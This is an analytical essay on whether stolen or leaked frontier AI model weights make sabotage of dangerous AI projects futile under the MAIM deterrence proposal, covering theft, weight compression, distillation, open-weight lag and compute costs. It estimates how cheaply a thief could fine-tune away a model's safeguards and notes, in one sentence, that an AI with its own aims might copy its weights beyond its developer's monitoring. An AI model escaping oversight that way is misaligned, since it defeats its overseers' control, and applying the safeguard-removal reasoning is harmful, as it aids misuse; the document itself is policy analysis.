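# Whether the spread of stolen AI models makes sabotage of dangerous AI projects futile

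## The argument that stolen weights make sabotage futile

Governments have begun to treat the most capable AI models as a matter of national security, and some strategists expect states to try to stop rival AI projects they fear. Sabotage here means deliberately disrupting another party's project, by anything from covertly tampering with its software to attacking a data centre. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, proposed a system of deterrence based on that expectation. Under this system, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), each great power holds back from a bid for AI dominance because it expects its rivals to sabotage the attempt.

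A trained AI model is a file, so thieves can copy it. If stolen copies have already spread to other governments, companies or criminal groups, sabotaging the original project may no longer remove the danger the saboteur feared. The strength of this objection depends on what a thief gets, what the saboteur feared, and whether the threat of sabotage can still influence a rival when carrying it out would do the saboteur little good.

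### The file and the factory

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. It starts as a program with a very large set of adjustable numbers. During training, specialised chips process enormous quantities of data and adjust those numbers until the program performs well. The final numbers are the model weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research organisation RAND, describes them as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model without repeating the training.

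A model's weights are far more expensive to produce than to copy. Training can occupy a cluster of more than 100,000 graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI work, according to the Modern War Institute at West Point. Copying the weights takes a storage device and some time. Unlike the owner of a stolen machine, the owner of a stolen model still has it and may not know that anyone else does.

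Thieves cannot take the rest of an AI project in this way. The project consists of the people, chips, data and software that train and improve models, and the chips are especially hard to hide or replace. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily, and that it relies on a supply chain which powerful states could block for months or years. Governments can control chips because they are physical objects, but Hendrycks and colleagues do not think the same is true of algorithms and data. Physical objects can also be attacked. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones caused structural damage to three Amazon data centres in the Middle East, and the fire-suppression systems then caused water damage, Brookings reports. An attacker cannot use drones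 to destroy a file without knowing where it is stored.

So sabotage works much better against the project than against a stolen copy. The thief gets only the model as it stood on the day of the theft, and needs his own chips, data and skilled people to build its successor.

That last point could weaken with time. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that favours an international halt to frontier AI. It warns that once AI systems can automate AI research, a country might reach dangerous capabilities very quickly even with limited compute, the computing power needed to train and run models. A country that stole such a system could then use it to do some of the work of a research staff.

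### What a state might be afraid of

Three different fears could lead a state to sabotage someone else's AI project, and writers on the subject often run them together.

One fear is that a rival will come to dominate. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists and engineers could develop weapons that undermine nuclear deterrence, and that its rivals could not rely on assurances that it would refrain. They think this would most plausibly happen through an intelligence recursion, in which fully automated AI research lets AI systems build their successors at machine speed and a lead of a few months may become unbridgeable. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether this prospect could tempt states into war to deny a rival the advantage. The state fears the gap between itself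 and the leader, so a very capable model that everyone has is much less alarming in this respect than a slightly better one that only the enemy has.

A state may also fear that its rival will lose control of what it builds. An AI system that pursues aims of its own would threaten every country, including the builder's allies, so the builder's nationality hardly matters. Hendrycks and Khoja think the greatest risk comes from the recursion, because humans would then be giving AI systems broad freedom to design their successors with little oversight. Barnett and Scher go further and regard loss of control as the default outcome if anyone builds superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) in the near term.

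The remaining fear is misuse, chiefly by terrorists and criminals who might use a model to make a pathogen or break into critical infrastructure. An article in CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, advises readers to assume that all frontier models will eventually know enough to give terrorists meaningful help unless guardrails prevent it. Those guardrails are weakest when the user has the weights. *Beyond the binary*, a Centre for Future Generations report on open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download), notes that others can get round such a model's built-in safeguards by fine-tuning it (training it a little further). Someone who steals a model's weights can do the same.

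### What MAIM promises, and to whom

Hendrycks and colleagues assume that any superpower would act before a rival could turn a lead in AI into permanent supremacy. The superpower's options form a ladder from covert tampering to open cyberattacks, then physical strikes on data centres, and finally broader hostilities beyond AI. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critical analysis, David Abecassis argues that the ladder gives the other side a chance to back down and lets an attacker find out whether milder methods suffice.

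The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power refrains from striking first because the other would strike back. But Hendrycks and Khoja insist that MAIM works differently, through preemption. A state disrupts a project when it perceives an imminent threat, without waiting for an attack, much as the United States has tried to head off Iran's nuclear programme. They give the intelligence recursion as an example of an activity that would justify sabotage. They aim only to delay such activity for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify.

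Wildeford and Delaney complain in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that the original paper leaves unclear whether it is making a forecast or a recommendation. It seems to be making both. The forecast is that states will want to sabotage threatening projects anyway, and the recommendation is that they do so within understood limits. The futility objection bears on both, since a state that gains nothing by sabotage has less reason to attempt it or to organise its security around the possibility.

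Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that threats of this kind work only on parties that weigh the consequences. They rely on deterrence to restrain the intentions of the superpowers, which will have dangerous AI regardless, and on nonproliferation to keep dangerous models, and the chips to run them, away from terrorists and other rogue actors. They concede that MAIM depends on nonproliferation succeeding, because it requires that only rational actors have dangerous AI.

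Their treatment of theft follows the same division. They think security that could keep out a superpower is implausible, and they count stealing a rival's weights as sabotage because it lets a superpower close the gap with the leader. But they also say that the spread of published weights is irreversible, and they treat the spread of dangerous models to rogue actors as a looming catastrophe. The proposal can therefore work if weights pass between Washington and Beijing, but not if the same weights reach a terrorist group. Barnett and Scher write that security at the main projects must be strong enough to prevent proliferation to non-state actors, but weak enough that countries can see each other's progress and sabotage each other. This is an odd requirement for a security team, and it is where the futility argument begins to have force.

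### Denial and punishment

Deterrence theory distinguishes deterrence by denial, which makes an act likely to fail, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens harm that would leave even a successful aggressor worse off. Abecassis's example of denial is supplying weapons to an ally so that it can resist an invasion. The usual example of punishment is economic sanctions in response to military aggression.

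MAIM deters mostly by denial. A government considering an intelligence recursion is meant to expect that its project will break down before it succeeds. The threat becomes one of punishment only at the top of the escalation ladder, where the targets are no longer AI projects.

Theft undermines deterrence by denial far more than deterrence by punishment. Denial aims to keep a dangerous capability from existing, or at least out of a rival's reach, and a stolen working copy means the capability exists anyway. Punishment requires a culprit that can be found and has something to lose, which is true of a government but may not be true of a clandestine group. Barnett and Scher argue that if advanced AI reaches many actors, some of them, such as suicide terrorists, will be difficult to punish. They conclude that deterrence would not apply in such a world and that states would have to defend against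 each offensive technology in turn.

### The argument in five steps

With these pieces in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. Someone steals the weights of a frontier model.
2. Copies of the weights reach many holders (a holder being any state, company, group or person with a working copy).
3. A state that fears the model cannot find and disable every copy.
4. Disabling any one project therefore leaves the danger in place.
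5. So the threat to disable it is hollow.

This argument is a reconstruction from several sources. Barnett and Scher come closest to making the whole case. They say that threats of sabotage are viable only if weights are kept from non-state actors, but they leave the rest of the argument to be inferred. The other parts come from authors who were addressing other questions, and some fit better than others.

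The best-supported part of the argument is that theft is possible. Wildeford and Delaney judged in 2025 that China very likely could steal a model if it wanted to. Hendrycks and Khoja, who defend MAIM, agree that security is weak, calling it remarkably lax at most AI companies and saying that well-resourced nations can access these companies' information. These judgments concern capable states and are not evidence that a criminal gang could do the same.

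The Centre for Future Generations cites the leak of Meta's language model LLaMA as a precedent for the spread of copies. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for the model's weights, and within a week users had posted them on several websites, in breach of the terms. The people who leaked LLaMA wanted to share it, whereas an intelligence service that stole a frontier model would have a strong reason to keep it to itself. This leaves a gap in the argument between the theft of a model and its spread to many holders.

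The same organisation observes that people can download a model, copy it and store it offline on multiple devices, and that tracing it after a theft or leak might be practically impossible. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliably observing rival states' progress is already harder than MAIM's proponents acknowledge, and those rivals are running large projects. Someone running or adapting a copy could be even harder to spot. Barnett and Scher note that if a dangerous capability takes only a little further training of an existing model, other nations may get no early warning and have little chance to prevent it.

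Authors who say that disabling one project leaves the danger in place are often talking about that project surviving the attack. Wildeford and Delaney say that the victim can rebuild destroyed data centres and move training to other facilities. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, says that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. The futility argument is instead that someone else could still have the model after the project is destroyed, and the support for this is mostly logical.

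Whether stolen weights make sabotage futile depends on which danger the sabotage is meant to prevent. If the fear is misuse, a copy held by a hostile group is the danger, and bombing the laboratory that trained the model does nothing about it. If the fear is domination by a rival, nearly the opposite is true, because other holders of the model narrow the leader's advantage. A commenter defending the MAIM paper beneath Wildeford and Delaney's essay says that stealing weights is arguably a maiming attack in itself. The state that fears domination still has to worry about the leader's next model, and the project remains the right target for stopping it. Loss of control falls somewhere between these cases, depending on whether a holder could develop a stolen model further or only run it.

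### Two conclusions that come apart

The final step of the argument combines two claims. The first is that sabotage would not work, meaning that a state which carried it out would be no safer afterwards, and the second is that nobody would believe the threat. People move from the first claim to the second because, as Wildeford and Delaney argue, a state that lacks confidence in the success of its attack cannot credibly threaten it.

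But a rival may doubt a threat for reasons that have nothing to do with stolen weights. Abecassis splits credibility into capability, the technical means to carry out the threat, and will, the resolve to do so despite the consequences for oneself. A state might be able to cripple a rival's data centres but be unwilling to risk the war that could follow. Or the rival's leaders may never have absorbed the doctrine. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) stresses that MAIM works only if key decision-makers already believe in it.

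More important for the futility argument, sabotage might fail to make the attacker safe and still deter the victim. The owner of a frontier project stands to lose billions of dollars of hardware and perhaps years of work, whether or not a thief abroad has last year's model. The prospect of that loss deters the owner, and stolen copies don't change the saboteur's ability to inflict it.

Stolen copies of a model may weaken a saboteur's will to strike the project that built it. If a strike would remove none of the danger, the rival running the project may decide that no one would risk escalation to carry it out, and so may not believe the threat. This argument is only as strong as the claim that the saboteur would gain nothing from the strike. A saboteur who fears the rival's next model more than the copies of its last one still has a motive to strike.

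## How one stolen copy could become many

Theft of a model weakens the reasons for sabotage only if enough other parties end up with copies. The evidence that a government could steal a frontier model's weights is fairly strong, but the claim that copies would then reach many holders is less certain, because the governments best able to steal a model also have good reasons to hide it.

### The record of theft so far

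As of early December 2026, there is no publicly confirmed case of thieves stealing a frontier model's weights and spreading them widely, and no well-documented case of a single state stealing such weights and keeping quiet about it.

The known incidents involved secrets other than model weights. In a 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, the director of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the misuse of AI, described how the hacking group Lapsus$ stole source code from Nvidia and Microsoft in 2022. He thought it only a slight exaggeration to call the group teenagers. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer on charges of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In a security test in September 2026,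 researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used Anthropic's model Claude to reach OpenAI's private code, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026). An intruder who can read a company's code may still be far from able to steal its weights.

The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that no theft has happened. Palisade's director argued that victims never detect most attacks by states, citing leaked records from America's National Security Agency (NSA) that list many targets missing from public reports of hacking. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, relays a Financial Times report that both companies could keep out criminal gangs but not reliably stop skilled hackers working for a government.

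The size of the file is one obstacle for a remote thief, because sending it out over a network takes time and defenders are more likely to notice a long operation than a short one. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that a thief could shrink a model's weights to between a sixteenth and a hundredth of their original size with little loss of performance, which could cut the time needed from months to days. If defenders had, to use invented numbers, a one per cent chance each day of spotting the intruder, a theft lasting 200 days would succeed about 13 per cent of the time. Making the file sixteen times smaller would shorten the theft to about 12 days and raise its chance of success to nearly 90 per cent.

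Brown and colleagues ran their main performance tests on models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, which are tiny by frontier standards, but they found signs that larger models may shrink even further. Dan Hendrycks, who helped devise MAIM, is on the team. Their result makes the first theft more plausible but has little bearing on how the model spreads afterwards, since anyone who already has the file can carry it on a disk.

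### Why a state would keep its copy

There is very little writing on what a thief would do with stolen weights. Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?* lists motives. He says he put the list together in about an hour, but his reasoning is easy to check.

He doubts that a state could make money by selling public access to a stolen model, because the original developer has more chips and could undercut it. He also doubts that the thief could learn much about AI research from the weights, since they reveal the model's design but little about how the developer trained it. He sees more value in stealing an unreleased model, especially one that speeds up AI research. In his hypothetical example, OpenAI has an internal model that makes its researchers five times as productive, and a lagging country that stole it could get the same boost and might overtake the leader.

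A thief who wants to overtake others has good reason not to share the stolen model, because the boost helps only while those others lack it. States have behaved this way with other secrets. Palisade's director recounts how China stole many of the designs for America's F-35 fighter and used them to build a similar aircraft of its own.

Exposure would also hurt the thief. Banerjee notes that a state caught with an American company's best model would face diplomatic consequences, and that the company would probably tighten its security, which could prevent the thief from stealing the next model (though he suspects that thieves would get many chances). He suggests that a developer could recognise its own model by training it in advance to respond to a secret phrase. Brown and colleagues tested forensic watermarks, which are hidden marks in the weights, and found them cheap and reasonably hard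 to remove. Both methods work only if the developer can examine the suspect model, so they pose little risk to a thief that keeps its copy on its own machines but might expose one that publishes it.

A state that mainly feared domination by a rival might instead want everyone to have the leader's model. Banerjee thinks it unlikely that a government would publish stolen weights, because of the diplomatic consequences. But the government could use the stolen model to improve its own country's models and then let its companies publish those. Much of the capability would spread that way, with no stolen file to trace. There is no public evidence that a state has done this.

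### How a copy could get away from the thief

A state that steals a model may fail to keep the copy to itself. To benefit from the model it has to let people use it, perhaps in research institutes, military units and favoured companies, and someone could steal it from any of these places. In the F-35 theft, Chinese hackers got into some of the less secure companies on the project and used that access to reach others. A country that spread a stolen model among its own contractors would be exposed to the same kind of attack, and its rivals' intelligence services would be looking for a way to steal it.

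Intelligence agencies lose files too. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that came from the NSA, and within a month the WannaCry attack used one of them to lock computers around the world, including some in British hospitals. The NSA wanted to keep those tools secret at least as much as a thief would want to keep a stolen model secret.

Insiders are a threat to the thief as well as to the original developer. Brown and colleagues left insiders out of their calculations because an insider can simply copy the weights to a portable drive. That person might work for another government, want money or believe everyone should have the model.

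A thief might also sell its copy. Banerjee guesses that another country might pay more than $100 million for a frontier model, but then gives reasons to doubt it. If models that anyone can download are only a few months behind, a buyer gains little by paying for a stolen one, and he assumes that only countries already competing to build the most advanced AI would be interested. Such a sale would have a precedent, since the Israeli company NSO Group sells phone-hacking software to governments. But a thief could instead sell access to the model without handing over the file, as AI companies do with their own models, and there would still be only one holder.

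A public leak would do the most to support the futility argument, because it lets an unlimited number of people get a copy at once. The 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA is the best-known example, but it is a poor guide to the theft of a closely guarded model. Nobody had to break in, because Meta had given the weights to outsiders, any of whom could pass them on. Later that year, Meta itself chose to publish the weights of the next version, Llama 2. The leak does show how fast a model can spread once one person with access posts it.

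Banerjee adds that the thief might be the model itself, since an AI system with aims of its own might copy its weights to computers that its developer does not monitor. A saboteur worried about loss of control would then have to find a copy that no government or group was keeping.

### Spread without stolen weights

States and companies can also get advanced capabilities without stealing a model. The simplest way is to download an open-weight model. Developers often publish these for commercial reasons. The Chinese company Moonshot AI stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity (Krywko, 2026, *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*). By publishing the weights, Moonshot could let other organisations run the model on their own machines, which would help it compete more widely with American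 companies that keep their weights private.

Openly releasing a model has the same effect as leaking it publicly. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that publishing a dangerous model creates a lasting risk of misuse.

Distillation, a less direct route, means training a model on another model's answers so that it picks up some of the other model's abilities. It requires only the access that any customer has, although companies' terms may forbid this use. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused Chinese companies of doing it on an industrial scale. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) names the companies as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies said that the companies had extracted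 billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also said that the companies had spread millions of requests across accounts and platforms, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar accusations earlier in the year.

A distilled model is usually much weaker than the one it learned from, as Brown and colleagues note, and the distiller still has to pay for its training. But the distilled model has its own weights, so the distiller can publish it without exposing a stolen file. Moonshot and Z.ai, two of the accused companies, have published some of the strongest open-weight models of 2026, so abilities may be passing from closed American models to Chinese ones and then to anyone who downloads them. It is unclear how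 much of those models' strength comes from distillation rather than the companies' own work.

### What theft adds

A stolen copy of the best closed model adds to proliferation only to the extent that it can do things the best open-weight model can't. Several groups have tried to measure how far open models lag behind closed ones.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the researcher Sebastian Raschka compared scores on a general index of AI ability. Raschka found on 3 December 2026 that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The research group Epoch AI keeps a similar index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, looks at hacking ability alone. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), ran their own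 tests on GLM-5.2, a Z.ai model from June 2026. An undated analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, draws on 17 benchmarks, some of which have questions that are not public.

| Source | Ability tested | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 3 months (6 for the best American one) |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, on GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
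| *How far behind are open models?*, undated | General | 4–6 months on public benchmarks, 8–10 on private ones |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

DeepSeek's own estimate of the lag for its V4 model, quoted by Lawfare, is three to six months. The larger gap on private benchmarks may be more realistic, since developers can train on public test questions, even by accident. Together, the figures suggest that a public leak of the best closed model now on sale would give everyone its abilities roughly three to ten months early.

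Those months matter to someone worried about misuse. AISI describes the gap as preparation time, when defenders can use the strongest closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools without safeguards. A leak would remove that time. But if the lag holds, a state that went to war to keep a released model out of dangerous hands would delay access to similar tools by less than a year.

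Open models may fall further behind closed ones. AISI found that two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had recorded. It cautions that its earlier results do not predict whether open models will make the same jumps. Developers could also widen the gap by keeping their best models to themselves. A rival can't distil a model it can't query, so theft would then be the main way to get one.

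All these measurements also begin when a closed model goes on sale. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A thief who takes a model months before its release gets a lead over the public that is longer by those months. Banerjee thinks these unreleased models are the most worth stealing, and they are also the ones a state fearing domination would most want to stop.

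### One thief, several states or everyone

The motives and routes described so far lead to three different situations for a would-be saboteur.

A single state thief is the scenario that best fits what is known about motives. A government steals the weights, keeps them on its own machines and tells no one, so only the developer and the thief have the model. If a third state then sabotages the developer, one working copy survives, held by a government with territory, data centres and much to lose.

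Several states could also end up with the model, even if the original thief shares nothing. If a company's defences cannot keep out one skilled intelligence service, they may not keep out another, and each could steal its own copy. States could also steal the file from one another or buy access to it. Probably only a small number would hold the model, because few governments have both the skill to steal a frontier model and a strong use for it. But each would hide its copy, so a saboteur might not know whether two states had the model or six.

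In a public leak, anyone can download the weights, including criminals and terrorists, and no government can recall them. People who argue that sabotage is futile usually mean this case when they refer to many holders. It is the kind of spread a state is least likely to want, but a single insider or hacker who disagrees with the state could cause it, and the risk grows with every person who has access. A public leak is hard to miss, so a saboteur would know that the model had spread. A state that suspects a rival of secretly holding a stolen copy would have to decide whether to strike without knowing if the copy exists.

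## What the holder of a stolen copy can do with it

What a holder can do with stolen weights depends mostly on how many chips it has. With two servers it can run the model and strip out the safeguards. To run the model as a workforce of thousands it needs a data centre, and to train a successor that keeps pace with the original developer it needs one of the largest data centres in the world. Training that successor takes more than 20,000 times as much compute as the two servers provide, so a stolen copy can be very dangerous in the hands of a small holder even if it is nearly useless to them for competing with the developer.

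### Running one copy

Chips can use a model's weights quickly only if the weights are in the chips' own fast memory, so the size of the weights sets a minimum number of chips. A stolen model with 2 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take up 2,000 gigabytes. AMD's MI300X and Nvidia's B200, two common AI chips, each have 192 gigabytes of fast memory, so the holder would need at least 11 of either chip to hold the weights.

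The figure of 2 trillion parameters is an assumption, because the developers of the leading closed models don't publish the models' sizes, but it is the right order of magnitude. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 has about 3 trillion parameters, according to *How we deploy Trillion-parameter frontier models on Cerebras* (Chieng, 2026), a technical post from the chip company Cerebras.

Eleven chips would hold the file but leave little room to use it. While handling a request, a model keeps intermediate results for the tokens it has read to avoid recomputing them, and each request needs its own space for these results. In Chieng's account of K3, Cerebras stores each parameter in half a byte, which makes each of the model's 93 layers about 16 gigabytes. Each Cerebras chip has 44 gigabytes of memory. The company gives a whole chip to each layer that keeps results for every token, and the remaining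 28 gigabytes determine how many requests the system can handle at once.

In the 2-trillion-parameter example, 11 chips leave 112 gigabytes free. If a long working session used 20 gigabytes (an assumed figure), the holder could run five at a time. Manufacturers usually sell these chips in servers of eight, so a more realistic set-up is two servers, or 16 chips. That leaves 1,072 gigabytes free, enough for 53 sessions. A holder short of chips could store each parameter in half a byte, as Cerebras does, and fit the weights on six chips.

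The holder's 16 B200 chips would cost about $2 million, including their share of the building and power supply. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) rates one B200 as equal to about 2.5 H100s, the older Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of computing power, so 16 B200s equal about 40 H100s. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of the New Carlisle data centre, which serves Anthropic, at $35 billion for the equivalent of roughly 700,000 H100s, or $50,000 each. A company or a rich criminal group could afford the 16 chips, and others could rent similar ones by the hour.

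### Removing the safeguards

Fine-tuning a model to remove its safeguards takes very little computing. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of training text: two to run the text through the model and four to work out how the parameter should change. Fine-tuning the 2-trillion-parameter model on 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, a generous amount for this purpose, would take about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations.

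An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best, and a training run might achieve a third of that. On these assumptions, the same 16 chips would finish the job in about two and a half hours. The real time could be shorter, because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. Adjusting every parameter would take several times more memory than running the model, but the holder can instead train a small add-on and leave the stolen weights unchanged.

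Anyone who can run a stolen model can probably also remove its safeguards. A developer can make removing them less useful by leaving dangerous material out of the original training data. The holder would then have to teach the model the missing subject, which takes expert knowledge as well as chips.

Making the model better at some kind of work is more demanding, because it takes many practice problems, a reliable way to mark the answers, and enough chips for the model to attempt each problem many times. Larger improvements cost more. A holder can also use the stolen model to teach a smaller one that runs on fewer chips. The developer can't detect or stop this kind of distillation, because the stolen model is running on someone else's machines.

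### Putting thousands of copies to work

A government that steals a model to speed up its own research wants many copies working at once. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) count an agent as one continuously running session of a model like those behind today's coding tools, which works 168 hours a week, about as many as four full-time employees. They estimate that the chips the industry can make from 2025 through 2027 could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's best models.

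A thief would have only a small share of those chips. If 16 chips run 53 sessions, 1,000 agents need about 300 chips and 100,000 agents need about 30,000. Running 100,000 agents would take up nearly all of Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which Cottier and Bye estimate has the computing power of 81,000 H100s. These numbers are rough because they are based on an assumed 20 gigabytes per session and leave out how fast each agent works.

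Speed matters a great deal for research. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in 2025, projects that a leading company will be running about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at the end of 2027, at 50 times human thinking speed, or 500 words a second. Chieng reports that Cerebras already runs models of several trillion parameters faster than that, at 1,000 to 2,000 tokens a second or more. But Cerebras needs 59 of its chips, each made from an entire silicon wafer, to serve K3 at such speeds.

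The forecast assigns only 6 per cent of the company's compute to running these researchers. Most of the rest goes to experiments, training and producing data. If that split is about right, a holder that wants to automate AI research needs roughly 16 times as much compute for other work as for the agents themselves. A holder with only enough chips to run the agents would have many researchers but could test hardly any of their ideas.

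Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that frontier models could not yet automate AI research and development, according to InnovationEval, Epoch AI's test of that ability. A stolen copy of a model now on sale would speed up a country's human researchers but wouldn't replace them.

### Training a successor

According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest training run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about 4 million times as many as the fine-tuning in the example.

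The table compares the holder's two servers with Horinger and with Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, which Cottier and Bye describe as the world's largest AI data centre. The computing power figures for the two sites are Cottier and Bye's estimates. The other figures use the same assumptions as before, namely that sessions rise in proportion to computing power and that training runs at a third of top speed.

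| Equipment | Computing power, in H100s | Sessions at once | Time for a training run the size of Grok 4's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two servers (16 chips) | 40 | About 50 | About 1,200 years |
| Horinger | 81,000 | About 100,000 | About 7 months |
| Colossus 2 | About 1.1 million | About 1.5 million | About 2 weeks |

If the fivefold yearly growth has continued since Grok 4 came out in July 2025, the biggest runs of 2026 took about 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations. A run that size would take nearly three years on Horinger and about 11 weeks on Colossus 2. A holder with only Horinger probably wouldn't have time to make mistakes and start again, as a developer with a site like Colossus 2 would.

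The holder can continue training the stolen model, which saves the whole cost of the first training run. For a country that is behind, this is the most valuable use of the weights. But the original developer can build on the same model with more chips, and it knows how it trained the model. To keep up, the holder needs a project about as good as the developer's, or it has to steal again.

### The chip gap between the United States and China

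China is the country most often named as a likely thief, and its developers are short of chips. Cottier and Bye used commercial satellite images of the Horinger site to estimate how much heat the cooling equipment on each building could remove, and from that how much power the computers inside could use. They then used figures for Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips Huawei had installed. They conclude that the site has about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones in operation. Colossus 2 has about 14 times as much computing power.

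Cottier and Bye put Horinger at between 36,000 and 141,000 H100s, so the true ratio could be quite different, but even the top of that range is only about an eighth of Colossus 2. Horinger is also probably one of China's biggest data centres. After a broad search, they found only two others in the country likely to match or slightly exceed it.

China trails the United States in total computing power as well as in comparisons of single sites. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72 per cent of the computing power chipmakers have delivered since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. By Cottier and Bye's figures, Huawei had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026. They count each 910C as 0.76 of an H100, so all of those chips together have about three-fifths of the computing power of Colossus 2. China also has older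 Huawei chips and some from Nvidia.

The gap is unlikely to close soon. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will grow to 141,000 H100s in early 2028. But Epoch AI also finds that the computing power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued, the largest would have about 5 million H100s in early 2028, and Horinger would have about 3 per cent of its computing power instead of 7.

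Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. Its main shortage now is high-bandwidth memory, the fast kind that holds a model's weights, which makes it harder both to run a stolen model and to train a new one. Huawei's 910C chip has 128 gigabytes of memory, so the 2-trillion-parameter model would need 16 of them for the weights alone. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its entire domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's, because Nvidia's chips will do much more computation with each gigabyte.

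Software is a further obstacle for a Chinese thief. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer to train on Western chips when they can get them. A thief with an American model would have to adapt it to Huawei's chips or find American ones.

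Chinese developers have obtained American chips in the past. According to Stewart, China reported importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia between April 2024 and June 2025, while Malaysia reported exporting only $0.6 billion to China. The difference is consistent with large-scale smuggling but doesn't prove it. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, lists smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented in data centres outside China, and the outputs of American models as the three sources that kept Chinese companies close to the frontier. He writes that Washington and the American AI companies moved to block all three in November 2026. He expects the American lead, which he puts at three to six months, to grow to nine. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also gives nine months as the upper end.

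These restrictions give a company that can no longer distil American models more reason to steal the weights, which would spare it a training run that it lacks the chips for. But the chip shortage would also limit what it could do with them. Judging by the chips delivered since 2022, China could run about a seventh as many copies of a stolen American model as the Americans could, if both used the same share of their chips for it. Those copies would still be valuable to a lagging country, but they wouldn't give it the lead unless it used them much better than the Americans used theirs.

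### Which fears need a large cluster

Misuse can take very little compute. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. The model worked backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached users. At an assumed price of $3 an hour for one powerful chip, $1,000 would pay for about 21 hours on the 16 chips of the example. Getting advice on a pathogen would take less compute, since a few conversations might be enough, but the attacker would still need a laboratory and the skill to use it.

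Some kinds of misuse need more chips. The Firefox test started from known flaws, and finding new ones in many programs at once, or attacking thousands of targets, could use hundreds of chips. But hundreds of chips fit in a few rooms, so a saboteur who fears misuse can't expect to find a dangerous holder of a stolen copy by looking for a large data centre.

Domination by a rival is at the other end of the range. An intelligence recursion would need chips for the AI researchers, far more chips for their experiments, and a site like Colossus 2 for training each new generation. Such sites are easy to see. Cottier and Bye, who work for a small research group, could make out water vapour above a cooling tower and the blur of turning fans in images that anyone can buy.

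Satellite images of a data centre can't show what its computers are doing, and some of the work could move elsewhere. Each copy of a model runs independently on a few servers, so a state could spread a fleet of AI researchers over dozens of ordinary data centres. Training is harder to split up, and Epoch AI notes that bigger single sites make it easier to train more capable models. The most visible part of recursive self-improvement is therefore training the next model. Barnett and Scher also think that rivals can see and sabotage today's projects because frontier training takes many thousands of chips, but caution that this could change.

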